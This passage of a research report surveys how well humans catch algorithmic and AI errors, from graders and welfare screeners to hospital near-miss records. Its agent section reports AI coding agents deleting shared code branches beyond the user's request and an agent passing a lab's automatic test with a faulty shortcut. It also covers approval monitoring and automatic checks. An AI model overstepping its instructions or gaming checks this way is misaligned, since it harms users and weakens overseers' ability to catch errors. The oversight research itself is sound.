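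The experts caught 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They missed nearly half of the four-point errors even though these meant a 5 where the score should have been 1, or the reverse. They caught 51 per cent of the scores that were too generous and 40 per cent of those that were too harsh. The Greek teachers also deferred more to an AI when it was harsh, but the experts' study included only 9 generous errors and 17 harsh ones, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

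The experts then revised their own scores in 21 per cent of the cases with a planted error and in 17 per cent of the cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

The experts noticed errors without correcting them, but they were not necessarily at fault. They had already given their own scores, so an expert who thought the AI was wrong could keep their original score, which was often the right response to a planted error.

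The result matters more for workplaces where the AI's score counts unless somebody changes it. If EduPanel had been used that way, the interception rate could have been from zero to about 44 per cent, depending on how often a low agreement rating led to a correction. A manager who looked only at revisions would have learned almost nothing about where the AI was wrong, because experts revised nearly as often when it was right. The agreement ratings were much more informative, which is a reason to ask reviewers what they think of an output as well as recording what they change.

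The standard for a wrong score was less objective here than in the Greek experiment. One researcher settled the correct scores after reading comments from the experts and the AI. The experts' first scores agreed only moderately with one another (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the "missed" errors may have been scores that an expert could defend, although the researchers had tried to remove such cases.

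### Advice that fits a stereotype

An overall catch rate can also hide differences between the people whom the decisions affect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in experiments on public sector decisions in the Netherlands, giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

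A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, had the same result. Participants followed the prediction more readily when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suspect that officials were more alert because the experiment came shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part. Even if they are right, there is still no direct evidence of selective adherence among working officials.

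The null result on automation bias means only that people did not favour the algorithm over an expert. They could still have followed both too readily, so the result gives little indication of how many wrong predictions they would catch.

If selective adherence does occur at work, an average interception rate would hide it. Suppose reviewers reject 70 per cent of wrong predictions about majority teachers and 40 per cent of those about minority teachers, and a tenth of the wrong predictions concern the minority. The overall rate is then 67 per cent, close to the rate for the majority.

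The child welfare studies do not point to the same problem. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, screeners investigated more of the calls that warranted the mandatory label for both Black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and most of that gap disappeared when teams had the score. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so this result is tentative. Neither study measured whether workers caught wrong scores less often for one group than for another.

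### What the better overseers had to go on

The rates in these studies are not comparable, because each study defined errors and measured how often people caught them differently. Still, faulty scores that were too low seem to have done little harm to the Allegheny screeners' decisions, while the Greek teachers corrected only about half of an obvious error.

Better information about the case is the natural explanation, and the screeners needed it. The fault corrupted the score but not the records, so anyone who checked the records could find what the tool had missed. If the false zeros had also been in the records, the screeners would have had only the caller's account to weigh against a misleadingly low score.

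But information can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers had everything they needed. They could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. The EduPanel experts could also check the planted errors against the video itself, since the researchers had excluded errors that required outside knowledge, and they missed more than half. (Outside knowledge does matter in ordinary use. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted it until the AI pointed it out.)

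The screeners used their own knowledge differently from the teachers. A screener has to read the allegation to do the job, and the score is one consideration among several, so an error in it has only a small effect on the decision. The teachers were given a finished mark and only had to approve or adjust it. They also had less reason to be careful, in a survey that took about seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents. The EduPanel experts formed their own view before they saw the AI's, which may have protected their scores, but they still did not catch most of the errors.

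More explanation might help teachers judge AI advice, or they might trust the explanations too readily. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial of whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues see the same two possibilities for the Allegheny tool. If the tool had displayed its inputs, screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

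The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records and reach a decision without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of experience among hotline screeners, urges agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve this knowledge when they introduce algorithms. Agencies could find out how much has been lost by having newer screeners decide some calls before they see the score.

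## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal in plain language and works toward it by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's databases. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent as a language model that turns the goal into steps, joined to an action layer that executes them. The case workers and teachers each had one score to check at a time, but an agent's supervisor may have to check dozens of actions, some of which take effect immediately.

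### What each way of supervising can stop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mistake by Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) and may have meant only those on their own computer. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

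A supervisor who approves actions one at a time can stop an error completely, for example by refusing a delete command before it runs, but only if the agent asks first. Most agents ask only about certain kinds of action, and users can often turn these requests off. Approval also works poorly when each step looks harmless but the sequence as a whole is wrong.

A supervisor who watches a log of the agent's steps sees a deletion as it happens. By then it is too late to prevent the deletion, but the supervisor can still stop the agent's next steps. Watching is therefore most useful for errors that build up, such as an early misreading of a file that would spoil all the later steps.

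Inspecting an agent's finished code can stop errors in it from causing harm, since faulty code does no harm until somebody runs it. But inspection at that stage cannot stop a harmful action the agent took while working, such as a deletion, and may not even reveal it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

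A result can also look right when the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the data for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

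Supervisors can also correct the agent's plan before it starts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described doing this and setting limits in advance. Corrections are easy at that stage because the agent hasn't acted yet, but it may still carry out a good plan badly.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch errors in an agent's finished code. All 36 participants could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent that wrote directly into the file. The work had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions.

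The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed visibly, with failed checks and a comment explaining why. In the last two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, an interception rate of 39 per cent. Visible failures have no comparable rate because participants could not move on until the checks passed. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the correct code.

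Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had also usually done more than run the required checks.

| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general extra check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
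| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a member's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. To catch it, a participant had to read the code closely, or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero.

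Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45 per cent) and fixed 28 of those, so most of the defects left unfixed were ones they had not noticed. For 29 of the 43 unfixed defects, they had not tested anything specific. Telling people which requirements the checks leave out would therefore probably help more than telling them to check more.

The 39 per cent is an average over six very different defects. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The average also combines two rounds. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round. The researchers then showed them their results, and they fixed 51 per cent in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose better what to check. The first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary work, where nobody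 stops people after three tasks to show them what they missed.

Skill also made a difference, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect, and those 11 tasks came from six people.

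### How the display of an agent's steps affects checking

If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies for Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots.

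In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this error, a detection rate of 50 per cent, but none of them got the right answer, so the interception rate was zero.

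The second study compared three summaries of finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display gave a written answer with links to supporting screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The third study compared the original display with a new one that added requirements, assumptions and links to the full list of steps.

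| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time | Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart (second study) | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | not measured |
| Citation (second study) | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | not measured |
| Specification (second study) | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | not measured |
| Original (third study) | 54% | 92% | 233 seconds | 3.6 |
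| New (third study) | 54% | 100% | 221 seconds | 4.8 |

The second study seems to favour the specification display, but each display came with different questions, and some may have been easier. For some questions, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as correct. The study did not measure confidence, but participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest catch rate.

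The third study is the better test because it balanced the questions between the displays. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but the published breakdown implies that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. All of the gain came from participants accepting two correct answers that had been wrongly rejected with the original display.

The new display did cut the average time for a successful catch from 271 to 230 seconds. It also seems to have made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, although with so few participants this result is only just distinguishable from chance. The green ticks beside the requirements may be the cause. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick.

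The rate in everyday use may be even lower than 54 per cent. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort at work.

### Errors caught in the X-ray experiments

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that arose in real work. One scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York used a team of agents to map nanoparticle samples with X-rays over three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and displayed the results.

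The system kept every message between the scientist and the agents. Afterwards, AI models searched these for corrections, defined as messages showing that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, the models identified who made the error, who first caught it and who fixed it. A human annotator checked 21 of these results and accepted 18.

The scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the specialist agents' errors in the three sessions. Agents caught the rest.

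| Who first caught the specialists' errors | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Lead agent | 12 | 31 | 23 |
| The specialist that made the error | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Another specialist | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 64 | 57 |

These figures exclude the lead agent, which made about as many errors as the specialists, or more. With its errors included, the scientist caught 19, 9 and 21 per cent of all errors.

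These percentages are shares of the errors that somebody caught, so none of them is an interception rate. Errors are also credited to whoever caught them first, and the scientist had no chance to catch those that an agent had already corrected. A low share for the scientist could mean that the scientist was inattentive or that the agents were quick. Some corrections also came after the wrong action had taken effect.

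The agents mostly found problems by reading code, files and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at pictures of the results and asking whether they made physical sense. In the third session, for example, the agents were supposed to be able to place measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The code had not applied the setting properly. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the analysis had assigned directions to places where the data showed no valid signal.

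Agents might have found these errors later, but not just by rereading the settings. So a scientist who catches a small share of the errors may still stop some that the agents are unlikely to catch. The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors the scientist made over the three sessions, such as giving the wrong data folder. Because the study had only one scientist, it cannot show what share of the agents' errors another person would have caught.

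### Permission requests and interruptions

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post put the figure at 93 per cent.

Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't distinguish a supervisor who refuses 3 per cent of requests at random from one who refuses 3 per cent because they are dangerous. The 97 per cent also leaves out actions that users never saw. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users grant more autonomy.

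A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because they may check the agent's work at other points. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in only 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns but objected to its work after about 46 per cent of prompts. Most of these objections came after the agent had finished its turn, when users could still have the code corrected before anyone used it but could not prevent actions the agent had already taken.

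Frequent objections are weak evidence of good supervision. In *SWE-chat*, users objected about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. Yet sessions where the agent wrote all the code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in shared sessions. Some users may also have objected because they changed their minds, not because they noticed an error.

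Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Or they may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes.

Researchers can test how carefully people approve an AI agent's actions by planting errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, and the refusal rate was lower in longer sessions.

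Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they refused about 3 per cent of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests overall, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. That would mean they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent but leaned very strongly towards approval.

The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so developers working on their own projects might catch more. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure. Even so, the rate is so low that people would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands in real work to stop most of them.

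### Whether people can keep up with agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents undermine human oversight because they produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review, and because users who get constant approval requests learn to approve without looking. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A supervisor reading 250 words a minute would need almost half an hour to get through them, and might answer the question sooner without the agents.

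Mitchell and colleagues add that supervisors who stop doing the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. The programming study fits part of this argument, since the least skilled participants missed the most defects, but it did not test whether using agents had made anyone less skilled.

Neither group concludes that people should stop supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses and displays that help supervisors regain their understanding of the work, and employers to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. Passi and Singh also want employers to give supervisors enough time and authority to act on what they find.

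Better displays have the least support so far, because people caught no more wrong answers with Microsoft Research's new display than with the old one. But the new display relied on the agent's own account of its work, and a display based on independent evidence might do better.

Better tests are more promising. Silent defects are those that the tests miss, so testing more requirements can expose some of them. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools should show which requirements remain untested. Someone still has to work out what could go wrong, and several participants in their study left that to the agent too, by asking it to write tests or handle unusual cases.

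Under selective escalation, an automatic check lets routine actions through and brings in a person only for the doubtful ones. Anthropic's version is called auto mode. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent.

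Auto mode did worse on mistakes that agents had made in real work. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. In every one of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so this sample also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

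These results are good evidence that automatic checks stop more dangerous commands than routine approval does. They don't show that escalation restores human checking, because the software made nearly all the catches. People may judge a few doubtful cases much better than a long run of routine ones, but the experiment could not show this because the testers saw ordinary requests.

Luthra and colleagues would instead have fixed software tests check routine operations, and leave scientific judgement and safety-critical approvals to people. Their records give this some support, since several of the scientist's most useful catches came from looking at results rather than approving commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who do this only occasionally, and know how much harm a mistake would do, may well catch more than 13.6 per cent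 of dangerous commands, but how many more is unknown.

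## What near-miss records show about oversight

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. For example, dosing software might propose ten times the right amount of a medicine. In one hospital, a pharmacist spots the dose and cancels it. In another, nobody notices, a nurse gives the dose, and the patient happens to tolerate it. Many records would list both as near misses, even though human oversight caught the error only in the first hospital.

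The term "near miss" has several definitions, as Becky Jones explains in Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. Jones directs data research at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects safety reports from hospitals. Pennsylvania uses the term only for errors that someone intercepted or corrected before they reached the patient. It counts these among its "incidents", along with errors that reached the patient and did little or no harm. Incidents make up 96 per cent of all reports, so treating them all as catches would greatly overstate how well oversight works.

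*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes that hospitals record whether each event reached the patient and whether a person, an alarm, the patient or chance revealed it. With both records, an analyst could identify the errors that an overseer caught.

### Medication errors that nurses and pharmacists catch

In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) distinguished errors that someone caught from errors that did no harm only by luck. They studied 11 units in two Boston hospitals from February to July 1993. Trained nurses visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about errors and read every patient's record. The team found 334 errors that had harmed a patient or could have.

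| Stage | Errors | Caused harm | Harmless by chance | Intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the medicine | 130 | 41 | 26 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 2 | 25 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses it | 38 | 4 | 21 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives it | 126 | 40 | 84 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 87 | 156 | 91 | 27% |

Of the 334 errors, 247 (74 per cent) did no harm. Staff intercepted only 91 of those, and the other 156 were harmless by luck.

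Nurses made 86 per cent of the catches and pharmacists 12 per cent. The study does not count how many errors each profession had the chance to see, so these figures are not interception rates. Nurses handle a medicine last, so they can catch mistakes from every earlier stage, but hardly anyone is left to catch theirs. Staff intercepted 70 per cent of the wrong doses that doctors ordered (35 of 50), but only 35 per cent of doctors' other errors (28 of 80).

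The 27 per cent depends partly on how the team counted errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, the team counted three errors, because each of them could have prevented it. The 334 errors came from 264 events. Staff stopped at most 34 per cent of those events, assuming every interception belonged to a different event.

Another bias probably makes the rates too high. The team learned of many errors from staff or from notes in the record, so it will have missed some that went unnoticed and did no harm.

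People made nearly all of these errors, and most of the faulty orders were handwritten. A nurse who doubts a doctor's order can phone to ask what the doctor meant. The nurse also sees the patient, and usually has not just read a fluent explanation of why the order is right. Staff might catch fewer AI errors for those reasons, or more if the errors are cruder than a doctor's. The Boston figures are therefore a baseline for how well people catch one another's mistakes, but a poor guide to how well they would catch an AI's.

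### How much goes unreported

Most near-miss records depend on somebody choosing to file a report. In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, according to NASA ASRS's *CALLBACK*, and the system receives more than 10,000 reports a month. NASA does not verify the reports, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*. They are useful for learning how errors happen and how people notice them, but they can't be used to calculate how often people catch errors, because crews can't report errors they never noticed.

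Hospitals have similar systems, which researchers have checked against direct observation. Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals for *What are incident reports telling us?* They found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which 539 were likely to cause harm. The records showed that staff had detected 118 of the 539, or 22 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 25 per cent), and had reported about 7. Incident reports therefore included roughly one in 77 of the serious errors, and one in 17 of those that staff had detected.

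The researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine. At least one error occurred in 2,043 of these, and nobody reported any of the errors.

The 22 per cent is less than half the rate at which the Boston staff intercepted doctors' ordering errors, even though detecting an error is easier than stopping it in time. The Sydney auditors searched for errors whether or not anyone had noticed them, which probably explains much of the gap and makes their error count the better denominator. They may have missed some catches, such as when a nurse phoned a doctor who rewrote the order without noting why.

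Even harm often goes unrecorded. The inspector general of the US health department traced known cases of harm among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, and found that hospitals had not captured half of them (HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*). Often the staff did not consider the event harmful. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals had captured only 14 per cent. Reporting may have improved, but the later review also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance.

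Staff have less reason to report an error that did no harm. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. In the previous year, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, and 31 per cent of those nurses had formally reported one. Most had seen several, so the share of near misses reported was probably lower. If we use the midpoint of each range in the survey, the nurses saw about 6,500 near misses and reported about 1,300, or a fifth. This estimate is rough because several nurses may have seen the same event. In *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital*, 22 per cent of staff said they would consistently document an error that someone caught before it reached the patient.

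### Orders that clinicians take back

Hospital software logs every order, so researchers can find some near misses without waiting for a report. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used these logs to look for orders placed for the wrong patient. Its "retract-and-reorder" rule flags an order that a clinician places, cancels within 10 minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

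To validate the rule, the researchers asked the clinicians what had happened. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 71 to 82 per cent) were wrong-patient orders. Using the rule, the researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phone interviews also overturned an earlier explanation. Focus groups and surveys had attributed the errors to clinicians clicking on the neighbouring name in a list. In the interviews, this accounted for 11 per cent of the errors, while interruptions accounted for 81 per cent.

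Similar rules can find other mistakes. At the large health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and took back 386,000 of them within half an hour. About 11,500 matched the wrong-patient pattern. In another 112,000 cases, the clinician reordered for the same patient but changed one detail, such as the dose.

These counts avoid the bias of voluntary reporting, but they include only errors that somebody caught. The 5,246 orders are the ones that clinicians noticed within minutes. If they noticed nine in ten, about 580 more got past them, and if they noticed half, another 5,246 did. The rule also counts only clinicians' corrections of their own orders, so it leaves out orders that a pharmacist queries or a supervisor cancels. Spector and colleagues suggest extending it to orders that one clinician places and another cancels, which would come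 closer to measuring oversight.

The same limitation affects experiments that use the rule. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three ordering screens. Compared with the usual screen, an alert asking clinicians to verify the patient's identity cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 per cent, and requiring them to re-enter the identification cut the odds by 40 per cent. Suppose clinicians using the usual screen made 100 wrong-patient orders and retracted 60. With re-entry, the number retracted could fall to 36 because clinicians made only 60 errors and still caught 60 per cent of them, or because they still made 100 errors but felt safer and noticed only 36. The count would be the same in both cases, although the first explanation is far more plausible.

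Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 per cent lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event when a child's record included a photo. A photo may prevent a wrong order, but it may also help a clinician notice one just after placing it, which would increase the number of events. If it does both, it prevents more errors than the 40 per cent figure implies.

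### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Three quantities determine how many caught errors appear in a reporting system:

near misses on record = errors × interception rate × share of catches reported

Suppose a hospital's count doubles from 60 to 120. Each of the last three rows would explain it.

| | Errors | Interception rate | Share reported | Near misses on record | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
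| Before | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 60 | 700 |
| More errors | 2,000 | 30% | 20% | 120 | 1,400 |
| Better catching | 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 120 | 400 |
| More reporting | 1,000 | 30% | 40% | 120 | 700 |

The errors that get through may have doubled, fallen by almost half or stayed the same.

*Enhancing Interprofessional Team Performance to Prevent Medication Errors in Emergency Care* reports that after emergency staff trained together to prevent medication errors, recorded near misses in prescribing rose from 113 to 151 over three months, or from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of visits. The training may have taught staff to catch or report more errors. Doctors may also have made more, since the two periods fell in different seasons. Harmful prescribing errors went from none to one, which is too few to help explain the increase.

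Jones says a rise in reports more often means staff are recognising and reporting more events. The Sydney study fits this, since the hospital with more incident reports had fewer errors at audit. Sometimes a count rises only because there are more patients. Pennsylvania received 326,672 reports in 2025, 3.6 per cent more than the year before (Patient Safety Authority, 2026), but the hospitals' rate fell by 0.5 to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days.

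As'ad recommends dividing near misses by patient days, but this only removes the effect of patient numbers. To get an interception rate, a hospital would have to divide by the number of errors, as with takeovers by test drivers in self-driving cars.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the total number of errors without finding every one. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many carry a mark.

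Suppose two reviewers independently check the same AI outputs. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, the 30 on the second list are half the total:

total errors ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so neither found the remaining 10 or so. Because these numbers are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total number of errors is wide, from about 50 to 70.

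The overseer can be one of the reviewers. The second list would then hold the errors the overseer caught at work, and the first would come from an auditor who saw the original outputs but not the corrections. The overseer's detection rate would be 30 ÷ 60, or 50 per cent, which equals the share of the errors the auditor found that the overseer also caught (20 ÷ 40).

The method fails if both people have the same blind spots. Suppose neither could see another 40 errors because the screen didn't show the information that would reveal them. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100 and the overseer's catch rate would be 30 per cent.

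Even a partial blind spot lowers the estimate if reviewers share it. Suppose 50 errors are easy and 50 are hard, and each reviewer finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Each list then has 50 errors, with about 34 in common, which gives an estimate of 74 instead of 100. Reviewers of AI output may well share blind spots, because the same persuasive draft can mislead both. The oncologists in Boston agreed with one another much more when they worked from the same GPT-4 drafts.

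Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on allergies, their lists will overlap less, and an overlap of 10 would raise the estimate from 60 to 120. False alarms also inflate it. If each reviewer listed five correct outputs as errors, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 60 to 79.

### Whether accidents follow near misses in a fixed ratio

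Safety managers often assume that near misses and accidents occur in a constant ratio. The best-known version comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he put the ratio at 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. If such a ratio held for AI errors, an organisation could estimate how many accidents to expect by counting its near misses.

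In current patient safety research, *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes incident reporting as based on the premise that many near misses usually precede a major harmful event and share its causes. Spector and colleagues write that near misses occur up to 100 times more often than errors that reach the patient.

The Boston data are strong evidence against a fixed ratio. For each error that caused harm, there were about 2 harmless ones each in ordering and administration, 8.5 in dispensing and 19 in transcription, all in the same hospitals over the same six months. The transcription figure rests on only two harmful errors, but the differences are still large. Pennsylvania, which counts far more kinds of event, records 24 incidents for each serious event. The proportion can vary even within one kind of accident. Jones reports that falls around the day of discharge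 were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as other falls in hospital.

Better oversight also raises the ratio of near misses to errors that get through. If staff improve from catching 60 of 100 dangerous errors to catching 90, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 9. An organisation that assumed a fixed ratio would read the extra near misses as a warning of more accidents, even though fewer errors were getting through.

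The claim about common causes is more defensible. An interrupted clinician may order for the wrong patient whether or not anyone notices, so preventing interruptions should reduce both near misses and harm. But caught errors are not a random sample of all errors. The Boston staff caught wrong doses twice as often as doctors' other errors, so a hospital that studied only caught errors would overestimate the share that are dosing mistakes and underestimate the share of the kinds its staff tend to miss.

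### What AI incident records contain

The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated content. Neither "near harm" nor "hazard" distinguishes an error that a person stopped from one that did no harm by luck. Both collections also depend on news coverage, so they miss cases such as a clerk quietly correcting a wrong benefit decision.

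MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that classifies the database's entries by harm severity, EU AI Act risk level, cause, and general and specific type of risk. None of these classifications records whether anyone caught the error in time. In a test on ten incidents, two expert reviewers agreed only weakly about severity (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They were judging harm described in news reports, and agreeing on the harm a near miss would have caused is presumably harder.

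American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent near misses. Harmful events therefore outnumbered near misses by four to one, the reverse of the pattern in hospital records. This ratio does not show that users rarely catch the devices' errors, because manufacturers filed about nine in ten of the reports and are unlikely to hear about a nurse who noticed a wrong insulin dose and did not give it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also found many entries missing from the FDA's database and others inaccurate, vague or misleading.

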